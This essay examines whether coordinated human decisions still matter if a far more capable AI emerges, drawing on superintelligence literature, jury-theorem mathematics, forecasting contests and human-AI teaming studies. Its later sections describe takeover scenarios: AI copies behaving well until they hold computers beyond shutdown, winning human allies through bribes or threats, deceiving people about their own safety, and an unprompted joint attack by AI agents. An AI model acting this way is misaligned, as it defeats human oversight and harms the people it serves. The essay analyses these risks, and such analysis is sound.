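# Whether joint human decisions can matter once a vastly more capable AI emerges

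## What is the argument that human joint decisions will stop mattering?

The futility argument is the claim that joint human decisions are pointless because an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people will later override their effects. On this view, such an AI will have its own aims and will reshape the world to suit them, however carefully people combine their knowledge and act on it together. Critics answer that people can still act well or badly before that happens, and that their actions may determine whether it happens at all. The dispute draws on AI research, philosophy and game theory, and it matters for practical choices, such as whether to start a treaty or research programme that would take decades to produce results.

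Suppose the world's governments set up a body to plan the next fifty years. It gathers forecasts from thousands of specialists, gives more weight to those with good track records, and produces a sound plan for energy, public health and the prevention of war. Governments fund the plan and follow it. In year five, a company switches on an AI system that is far more capable than the planners and has aims nobody intended. Those aims require land, electricity and raw materials, which the system is able to take. By year ten, none of the plan is still in force. According to the futility argument, the planners wasted their effort, and would have done so even with a better plan.

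### Pooling, coordination and superintelligence

The world body both pooled knowledge and coordinated action. Pooling knowledge means combining what many people know into one judgement by voting, averaging, markets or deliberation. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several reasons why this works: random errors tend to cancel in an average, members of a group catch one another's mistakes, and specialists contribute skills that no single person has. Coordination means many people or institutions acting on a shared plan. It takes incentives and trust as well as knowledge, because pooling knowledge doesn't make a government keep its side of a bargain. A joint decision is a choice that people reach by pooling knowledge and carry out by coordinating.

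If a more capable AI judges better than any group of people, pooling their judgments becomes redundant, but people could take its advice and go on acting together. Their coordination fails only if the AI can break it or can do without the people involved.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific discovery, sound judgement and dealing with people. The definition excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The world body would therefore not become a superintelligence however many experts it hired.

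In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom separated three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. More members or better organisation improve it, and it does best on work that divides into parallel parts.
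- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

The world body competes on the collective dimension, where it can always recruit more people, but recruiting helps little with the other two dimensions. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner. Organisations also tend to react slowly. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the firm may have spent months or years working out its procedures for dealing with theft.

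*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines superintelligence by comparison with large groups of people. Such a system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. By this definition, the AI outthinks a body like the one in the example, though whether anyone will build such a system remains open. Genewein and colleagues add that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence, so even an AI that outthinks the planners could not do just anything to them.

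### The premises

The futility argument has five premises.

- (1) A far smarter and faster AI will exist.
- (2) Its values will differ from ours.
- (3a) Once it exists, human coordination cannot resist it.
- (3b) Nothing people decide beforehand changes whether it comes or what it wants.
- (4) A decision matters only through its lasting effects.

These premises imply that joint human decisions, including today's, do not matter. Premises 1, 2 and 3a describe a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own gain lasting control of the world's future against human wishes. A takeover wipes out the effects of any plan that still needs people to carry it out. An early decision could outlast a takeover by shaping the AI itself, but premise 3b rules this out. Under premise 4, decisions with no lasting effects do not matter. The argument works much the same way for gradual disempowerment, in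 which people might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture without any seizure of power.

The conclusion follows only if all of the premises hold. Without premise 1, nothing would override the plan. Premise 1 also doesn't specify when the AI will emerge. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a future dominated by AI need not arrive soon or suddenly. If the AI came in year forty-five, the plan would already have achieved most of what it was meant to.

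If premise 2 is false and the AI shares human values, it would probably replace the world body's plan with a better one that serves the same ends. Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligence to estimate how they would have judged various outcomes after thinking about them for a very long time. Human planners would then be unnecessary, but events would still follow human aims. Premise 2 also needs to be stronger, because a difference in values does not by itself produce a conflict. An AI might care about something so remote from human affairs that it left the plan alone. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) supplies the missing step by arguing that even an AI that bears no one malice may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

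If premise 3a is false and people can resist the AI, they can contain it or bargain with it, and the plan may continue past year five. If premise 3b is false, the planners could have used their first five years to delay the AI or influence the goals its makers gave it. If premise 4 is false, five years of working hospitals matter even though the hospitals later close.

### Where the premises come from

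The expectation behind premises 1 and 3a dates back to at least 1951. That year, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".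 Later writers often drop this condition. For example, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, ends the quotation just before it. The full passage leaves open whether people could control the machine. Good evidently thought that human choices mattered, since his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Bostrom's 2003 paper comes closer to the futility argument than Good's does. Premise 3a matches his view that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled, able to kill off other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference. He was less committal about its values than premise 2 requires. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, and equally one whose highest goal was to serve humanity. He also accepted part of premise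 3b, writing that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably develop it sooner or later.

Yet Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from the futility argument, writing that the choice of the top goal is "of the utmost importance". He reasoned that an agent evaluates its options, including changing its goals, by the goals it has at the time. An agent that wants X will see that coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, so it will normally decline to change. If that holds, the AI will keep whatever goal its builders gave it. It would then pursue that goal, good or bad, with the same power that makes later resistance hopeless. Bostrom restricted the argument to a system with a definite, clearly identified top goal. He doubted that humans have one, and it is not obvious that an AI trained on human writing would have one either. His 2014 book made a similar argument. The fate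 of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity could end up in the gorillas' position, but humans get to make the first move.

Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected the fatalist position. They wrote that "there would be no point in trying to intervene" if the outcome were predetermined, but they denied that it is. They listed better ways of aggregating expert opinion and methods for international cooperation on AI among the things that could improve the odds. They had little faith in a treaty restricting AI worldwide, because the technology's benefits and the competitive advantage it brings would make such a treaty hard to enforce.

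### Is the future already fixed?

The writers who did most to spread premises 1 and 3a thus rejected premise 3b, at least about the AI's goals. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend 3b in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose.

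Much of the evidence Barnett and colleagues give is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also argue that societies give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many developed nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They consider a generation of restraint on human cloning weak evidence against this claim, because cloning would take decades or longer to confer any advantage.

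This is decent evidence that a useful technology tends to appear once its prerequisites exist, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would want. Hall's and Héroult's processes produce the same aluminium, whereas two equally capable AI systems could have quite different goals, as Bostrom's paperclip maker and servant of humanity do. The essay therefore supports the part of premise 3b about whether the AI will arrive, but offers almost no support for the part about its values. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people can delay a technology's arrival, and a delay is useful if anyone uses it to work on the AI's goals. They expect full automation to be good for people and want to hasten it, so they are not making the futility argument themselves.

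Jan Kulveit, replying on LessWrong, objected that the essay assumes humanity's ability to act as a unit cannot change. He granted that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argued that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path through the possible technologies. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can already influence which technologies advance faster. Both replies show at most that people can steer technology, and someone could accept them and still expect people to steer it badly. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) regard prominent disputes about AI's future more as philosophical disagreements over the history of technological change than as disagreements about the technology. If they are right, better measurements of AI systems alone will not settle premise 3b.

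### The interim reply

The interim reply to the futility argument is that acting rationally still matters as long as no takeover has occurred. People often conflate its two versions. If a good plan is worth *B* more than a careless one before the takeover and *A* more afterwards, it is worth *B* + *A* more in total. Premises 1 to 3b imply that *A* = 0, and premise 4 is that we should ignore *B*.

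The weak form of the reply rejects premise 4 and insists on *B*: the time before a takeover has value of its own. A university teacher commenting on *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, said they would keep spending time with family and doing a job they loved, however much time was left. Similarly, a child saved by the world body's vaccines in year two has three more years of life by year five, and those years are good for the child whatever comes next. The weak form is compatible with everything the futility argument claims about AI, but it justifies only what brings benefits early. It doesn't justify a power station due to open in year twelve, and most of a fifty-year plan is similarly slow to bring benefits.

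The strong form rejects premise 3b. It holds that *A* is not zero, because decisions in the interim change whether a takeover happens or what goals the AI has when it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue this. If they are right, *A* could be vastly larger than *B*, since it covers the whole future after the AI arrives. But the strong form also requires that someone knows which decision would help, and that the decision reaches the people building the AI before they finish. Even if premise 3b is false, *A* would still be zero for a world body that spent its five years only on energy and health.

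The two forms can also support different policies. Pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up, might postpone medical advances that would benefit people alive now. That gives someone who cares only about *B* a reason to oppose pacing, while someone who cares about *A* may well think the delay is justified.

Both forms assume that the interim is still under way. As of late 2026 it is, since no takeover has occurred. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to match a typical person across most cognitive tasks. They report that these models have produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security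 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They rely largely on OpenAI's own reports for the mathematics and the security flaws.

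## Can many people thinking together match a far more capable AI?

In theory, enough mediocre judges can together be more accurate than a very good one, as long as their mistakes are independent. But people read the same news, study the same textbooks and increasingly consult the same AI models, so their mistakes overlap, and beyond a fairly small number each extra person adds almost nothing. In early 2026 a team of expert human forecasters performed about as well as a team of the best AI forecasting systems. A superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would far outperform such a human team.

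### Why pooling works

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, the jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the group becomes more likely to be right as it grows, with a probability that approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right, and the best group is a single person.

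If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. Accuracy improves because errors cancel. Among 101 voters, the correct option leads by about 20 votes on average, while chance typically shifts the lead by only about 10, so the wrong option rarely wins.

Giving everyone one vote wastes information when some people know more than others. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates it. Each voter gets the weight ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right, and the side with the larger total wins. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of an option by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and two such votes multiply them by 2.25. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication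 into addition, which is why the group can add up weights. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The rule is optimal only if the voters are independent and the group knows how reliable each of them is.

Weak voters can still be useful under this rule. Suppose two experts are right 90% of the time and three laypeople 60% of the time. With one vote each, the five are right 88% of the time, less often than one expert alone. If each expert's vote counts for a third and each layperson's for a ninth, the group is right 93% of the time. The laypeople never overrule two experts who agree, but they decide the vote when the experts disagree. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) uses these weights to make the same point, and credits Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman with some of the early intuitions behind it.

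Suppose that people who are each right 60% of the time disagree with an AI that is right 99% of the time. Each person's vote has a weight of 0.405 and the AI's has a weight of 4.60, as much as 11.3 people. A net margin of 12 human votes against the AI, such as 36 people against 24, therefore overrules it. At exactly that margin, the odds are about 130 to 99 in the crowd's favour, so the crowd is right in about 57% of such cases. The required margin grows slowly as the AI improves. An AI that errs once in a thousand answers has a weight of 6.91, and a margin of 18 votes overrules it. On these assumptions, a large enough crowd could correct any imperfect AI.

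### Shared mistakes

The independence assumption fails, and *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* calls it "quite unrealistic" for voters. In the extreme case, where everyone relies on the same source, they are all right or all wrong together, so a million people are right exactly as often as one.

Most crowds fall in between. Let *r* be the average correlation between two voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they are identical. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. With correlated votes, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n*−1)*r*)/*n*, the same as for *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*) independent votes. This equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. For 1,000 people who are each right 60% of the time, the results are as follows.

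| Correlation *r* | Independent voters the crowd is worth | Chance that its majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 91 | about 97% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 75% |
| 0.3 | 3 | about 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

At *r* = 0.1, the thousand people count as ten, and adding the rest of humanity would not raise that number. Even if all ten agreed, their combined weight would be 4.05, less than the AI's 4.60.

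This way of counting is an approximation. The formula gives the exact variance of an average, but a majority's accuracy also depends on which people err together and on which questions, and many different patterns of shared error produce the same average correlation. A nearly unanimous crowd could be stronger evidence than ten agreeing votes. A group can also judge well despite some dependence among its members. *More, better or different?* (2024) notes that Ladha proved a version of the jury theorem for jurors who are not independent.

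Information that makes each person more accurate can make the crowd less accurate. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants estimated companies' earnings. Access to public information improved their individual estimates but made the crowd's estimate worse, because participants gave too little weight to what they knew privately. AI advice can have the same effect, according to work reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026).

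If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right in 98% of cases. Suppose they all then start consulting the same AI model, which raises each person's accuracy to 65% but gives their errors a correlation of 0.2. Their majority is then only as accurate as that of about five independent people, and its accuracy falls to 76%.

For the same reason, a group should value unusual sources. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the others already think. The survey also describes a study in which deliberation made groups of different AI models more accurate, but not groups of copies of one model. These findings are a little reassuring for people, who could be weaker than an AI and still have something to add.

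### Crowds and computers in chess

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an online game against the World Team, which anyone could join. Microsoft sponsored the match, which was played at one move a day, and the team chose its moves by vote. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, with over 5,000 voting on a typical move. Many were poor players, and on one move 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves. Yet the team lasted 62 moves before it resigned. Kasparov admitted that he often couldn't tell who was winning, and he thought the game turned decisively in his favor only after move 51.

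Voting alone doesn't explain this. In an earlier match with a different system, another World Team had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov. The team that faced Kasparov had a discussion forum and four official advisers, all strong teenage players. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, read the forum closely while most of the experts ignored it. She built a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each line. The tree saved people from repeating each other's analysis and gave voters something to refer to. Stronger players, including the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began sending their ideas through her. On move 10 she proposed a new move that Kasparov called great, and from then until move 50 the World played her recommendation every time.

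Kasparov claimed that his real opponent was Smart Chess, Krush's management team. Krush replied that many other people's contributions had shaped her advice. Either way, the thousands of voters didn't have equal influence. They came close to following the weighted rule, giving most of the weight to one well-informed adviser. The bad votes were scattered over many different moves and cancelled out. The slow pace also removed some of Kasparov's advantage, because everyone had time to consult books and computers and try out moves on a board, but he could read much of the World's discussion. The World lost, and this was only one game, but the team played far better than its average member and arguably better than its best.

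Chess players also tried working with machines. Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he organised a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both men, which wiped out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

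In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a specialized chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process, because they were skilled at getting their computers to look deeply into the positions that mattered.

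Human partners stopped adding strength to engines some time after 2005, though it is hard to say exactly when. Engines are now so strong that few players would expect to improve on an engine's move by overruling it. A partner helps by noticing when the engine is wrong, but as the engine's mistakes become rarer and subtler, more of the moves that look like mistakes to a person will turn out to be good. Kasparov thought that matches between people and machines were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong". People apparently remained useful as partners for only a little longer.

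### When people work with AI

Experiments outside chess follow a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, before most of today's systems existed. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (both differences are Hedges' *g*).

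The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments included both situations, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

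This is bad news for anyone who hopes to improve a superintelligence's answers by having a person review them. But the −0.54 reflects both what the person and the AI knew and how the experimenters combined the two, so it doesn't show that people must always make the answers worse. A person who always deferred to the AI would match it exactly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons could be used for the second result, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30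 papers at each stage by hand. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so their results probably lag some way behind the best current models.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although that finding is exploratory and other features of those experiments might explain it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) went back to the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found that combinations did somewhat better when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. People seem to need practice at telling a good explanation from a merely persuasive one, and they can get it only on questions whose answers somebody can check.

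### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is a good test of pooled human judgement because people can't look up the answers in advance but can check their forecasts later. Researchers have closely studied the most accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

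AI systems have been catching up fast with human forecasters. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could overtake its general community by April and its selected professional forecasters, the Pros, by mid-2027. It was then partway through a tournament between ten Pros and purpose-built AI forecasting systems, or bots. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions. It then scored the bots against the Pros, with zero meaning equal accuracy and a negative score meaning the Pros were more accurate. The bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the newer score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between the two teams could easily be chance.

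The Pros were still ahead in some respects. They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, although the bots often won by more when they won. As individuals, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Pooling also had limits for the bots. Teams that counted every bot equally performed about the same with anywhere from two to ten members, but performance fell as Metaculus added weaker bots, and a team of all 173 was clearly worse.

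By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the human data are rather old, as the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

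On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup is open to anyone, so the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches and doubts that they prove AIs and human forecasters are equal.

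I would not put much weight on any single one of these results.

They differ in questions, entrants and scoring, but in all of them a gap that was large in mid-2025 had nearly or entirely closed a year later. AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work, while one from an AI company takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

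A body planning fifty years ahead would need to forecast what happens if it adopts a policy, compared with what happens if it doesn't. These contests barely cover such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Nobody has had time to test AI forecasts over decades. Humans may have an edge on conditional questions, but there is little evidence that it will last.

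### Do human forecasts still improve AI forecasts?

People can improve an AI's forecasts even when their own are less accurate. Suppose an AI's forecasts have a typical error of *a*, a human team's have a larger typical error of *h*, neither is biased, and the two sets of errors have correlation *ρ*. Mixing a little of the human forecast into the AI's reduces the error whenever *ρ* is less than *a*/*h*. If the human errors are twice as large as the AI's and uncorrelated with them, the best mixture gives the human forecast a weight of one fifth and cuts the mean squared error by 20%. If they are ten times as large and still uncorrelated, the best weight and the improvement are both about 1%, and a correlation of 0.1 would eliminate the improvement.

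Whether adding people's forecasts to an AI's improves accuracy depends as much on the weight they get as on the information they add. If the people's forecast has twice the AI's typical error, a plain average of the two is worse than the AI's forecast alone, even when their errors are unrelated. So a test that finds no benefit from adding people may have given their forecasts too much weight.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), found that neither pooled human judgements nor combinations of people and AI beat the best AI model at predicting which technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors assessed 30 projects that were still raising money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one, while the human evaluators' ranged from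 0.04 to 0.45. The study covered only 30 projects, all of one kind, so the result may not carry over to questions on which people have better private information.

People have done better against AI when they bet money in large markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than busy prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. The system's errors differed enough from the market's to make the two worth combining. However, traders increasingly use AI, so market prices no longer reflect only human judgement.

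How people use the AI also seems to matter. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) ran a pilot with questions from the prediction market Polymarket. She scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, and the four AI models averaged 5.5 on their own. Of the people with access to a model, 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 10.4. Nine used it to confirm what they already believed and scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine reasoned back and forth with it, looking for what the model or the market might have missed, and scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5.

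Those nine people are the best evidence here that a person can still add something to a better forecaster, but nine is a small sample. Ming sorted participants into styles after watching how they worked, so the style may not have caused the accuracy. The group's advantage over the average AI model was also borderline statistically significant. Ming is planning a larger replication.

### Forecasts about AI itself

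The futility argument depends on when a far more capable AI will arrive, and pooled forecasts have done badly on this subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Among the failures, the article includes their summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year.

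Forecasters disagree about what went wrong. Some see a single underlying mistake. Progress in mathematics, programming and other fields has common causes, so someone who underestimates those causes will be wrong about all of these fields, and many misses may be little more evidence of bad forecasting than one. Others suspect the method. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly if AI is changing faster than anything on record. A forecaster who reasoned from a general theory about the effects of more computing power might have done better.

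On either account, a larger panel would not have helped much, because its members shared the error. AI forecasters have made the same mistake, so people can't simply hand the question to them. A planner shouldn't dismiss an early takeover because a panel's median date is decades away, but past underestimates don't show that one is coming soon.

### Accuracy and honesty

All of these comparisons assume that the AI reports its best answer, but an AI with aims of its own might not. It could forecast elections and oil prices accurately for years, then mislead people about whether it was safe to put it in charge of a power grid. Its record would justify a weight of 4.60 on similar forecasts but would be little evidence that it could be trusted on questions about its own safety.

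Even occasional deception would greatly reduce the weight of the AI's vote. If the AI knows the answer 99% of the time but reports the opposite of what it believes one time in ten, its reports are right 89% of the time. Its weight falls from 4.60 to 2.11, and a margin of six independent human votes, rather than twelve, is enough to overrule it. In practice nobody would know the rate of deception, and an AI that wanted to deceive people would do so where it mattered most and where they were least able to check.

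Human judgement may therefore be worth keeping even where it lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that comparing people working with AI to people working alone can be the right test when an AI does not align with human values, since handing over the task is then not an option. In the fake-review experiment, keeping a person in charge lowered accuracy by four percentage points. That loss might be worth accepting as protection against an AI that sometimes lies, though it would be a waste if the AI were honest.

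The protection depends on how well people can notice a lie. Someone who reads the AI's answer first and then agrees with it adds no independent evidence, so reviewers should form their own view first. They should also concentrate on claims they can test. A second AI could do some of the checking, but it might share the first one's errors or aims if both came from the same training process. People may not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning at all. They could still refuse to act on advice they cannot check, if they have kept the power to refuse.

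## How would such an AI take away the power of human coordination?

An AI could take away the power of human coordination in two ways. In a sudden takeover, it would overpower people acting together. In gradual disempowerment, people could still vote, strike and sign agreements, but fewer and fewer institutions would need their cooperation. A superintelligence could plausibly do either. An AI only somewhat better than an individual person probably couldn't do much alone, because people get most of their power from the societies they live in. Large numbers of such systems working together are a more serious threat. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

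### Whose goals would the extra thinking serve?

Premise 3a requires that AI systems with bad goals exist and, as *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) notes, that they be capable of taking control of the future at the scale on which they are likely to exist. In 2023, Grace suggested estimating whether they could by counting how much thinking would go towards each side's goals. The world's 8 billion people do about 8 billion years of thinking a year. AI could eventually do so much more that she left out human thinking and asked only how AI thinking would be divided among those goals.

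She distinguished agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, from tools such as a route planner. Agents would think partly about the work people gave them and partly about their own goals, and they might gain control of some of the tools. She called a goal bad if achieving it would ruin the long-term future by human standards or use up the resources people need for anything else. The percentages below are her guesses from 2023, and she said that she had made them up.

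| Step | Guess | Hours, out of 100 hours of AI thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AI thinking done by agents | 28% | 28 |
| Agents' thinking that serves their own goals | 50% | 14 |
| Tools' thinking that agents come to control | 20% | 14.4 |
| Total serving AI agents' own goals | | 28.4 |
| Share of those goals that are bad | 50% | 14.2 |

On these guesses, people direct the other 71.6 hours, about five times as many as go to bad goals. But they use some of those hours to sell things, entertain themselves and compete with one another, rather than to make the long-term future good. If they put a fifth of the hours towards good futures, good and bad goals get about equal amounts of thinking. If they put in a tenth, bad goals get twice as much. People could therefore control most of the world's thinking and still put less of it towards good goals than goes towards bad ones.

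The guess about how often AI systems acquire bad goals matters more here than the guess about how many of them are agents. If agents did 60% of AI thinking instead of 28%, the hours serving bad goals would rise only from 14 to 19. If 90% of agents' goals were bad instead of half, the hours would rise to about 26. Nobody has a good way to measure how often AI systems acquire bad goals.

A single average could hide the dangerous cases, so Grace also varied her guesses. In 27% of the resulting cases, more thinking went toward bad goals than good ones. She then lowered her estimate of disaster by this route to about 18%, because AI systems with different bad goals would hinder one another and because thinking is only one of the resources that matter. If people own the machines and collect whatever the AI earns, being clever doesn't automatically make the AI rich.

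The method treats an hour of thinking as equally valuable whoever does it, which suits AI systems of roughly human ability. A superintelligence might achieve more in one hour than people could in a thousand, in which case 14 hours of its thinking could easily outweigh 71.6 hours of human thinking. Human coordination also affects the result directly, since an hour one government spends frustrating another does nothing for either's future.

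### A sudden takeover

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AI systems of ordinary human ability could defeat all of humanity if there were enough copies and they worked together. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates, and assuming that human-level AI arrived around 2036, he calculated that its developer could run several hundred million copies for a year on the computing power used to train it. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more copies.

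Speed adds to the advantage of numbers. If governments take a month to agree on a response, AI systems that think ten times as fast as people get the equivalent of ten months to prepare for it.

Karnofsky expects that AI systems planning a takeover would behave well until they had computers that people couldn't reach to switch off, perhaps obtained with the help of human allies they had persuaded, paid or threatened. He compares them to the population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks and rises up when it has a real chance. If he is right, people might see only scattered trouble before the decisive attempt, and most would keep using AI in the meantime.

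Shutting down an AI is also a coordination problem. Suppose twenty countries host an AI's computers, and each has an independent 95% chance of switching them off. The shutdown succeeds only 36% of the time if all twenty must act, but more than 99.9% of the time if fifteen are enough. If the AI uses bribes, threats or false information to lower each country's chance to 70%, those success rates fall to less than 0.1% and 42%. An AI could therefore defeat a coalition without fighting most of its members, if a few refusals are enough to save it.

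False information can stop people from acting together even when they agree. In a 2025 lecture reported by Columbia University, the economist Glen Weyl explained that groups depend on common knowledge, which means that people know each other's beliefs as well as their own. A person who wants to protest may stay home if she thinks nobody else will come. Weyl gave the example of China's "50 Cent Army", which floods social media with distracting and divisive posts to stop the public from forming a shared understanding. An AI that could write millions of convincing messages might have the same effect without changing anyone's private opinion.

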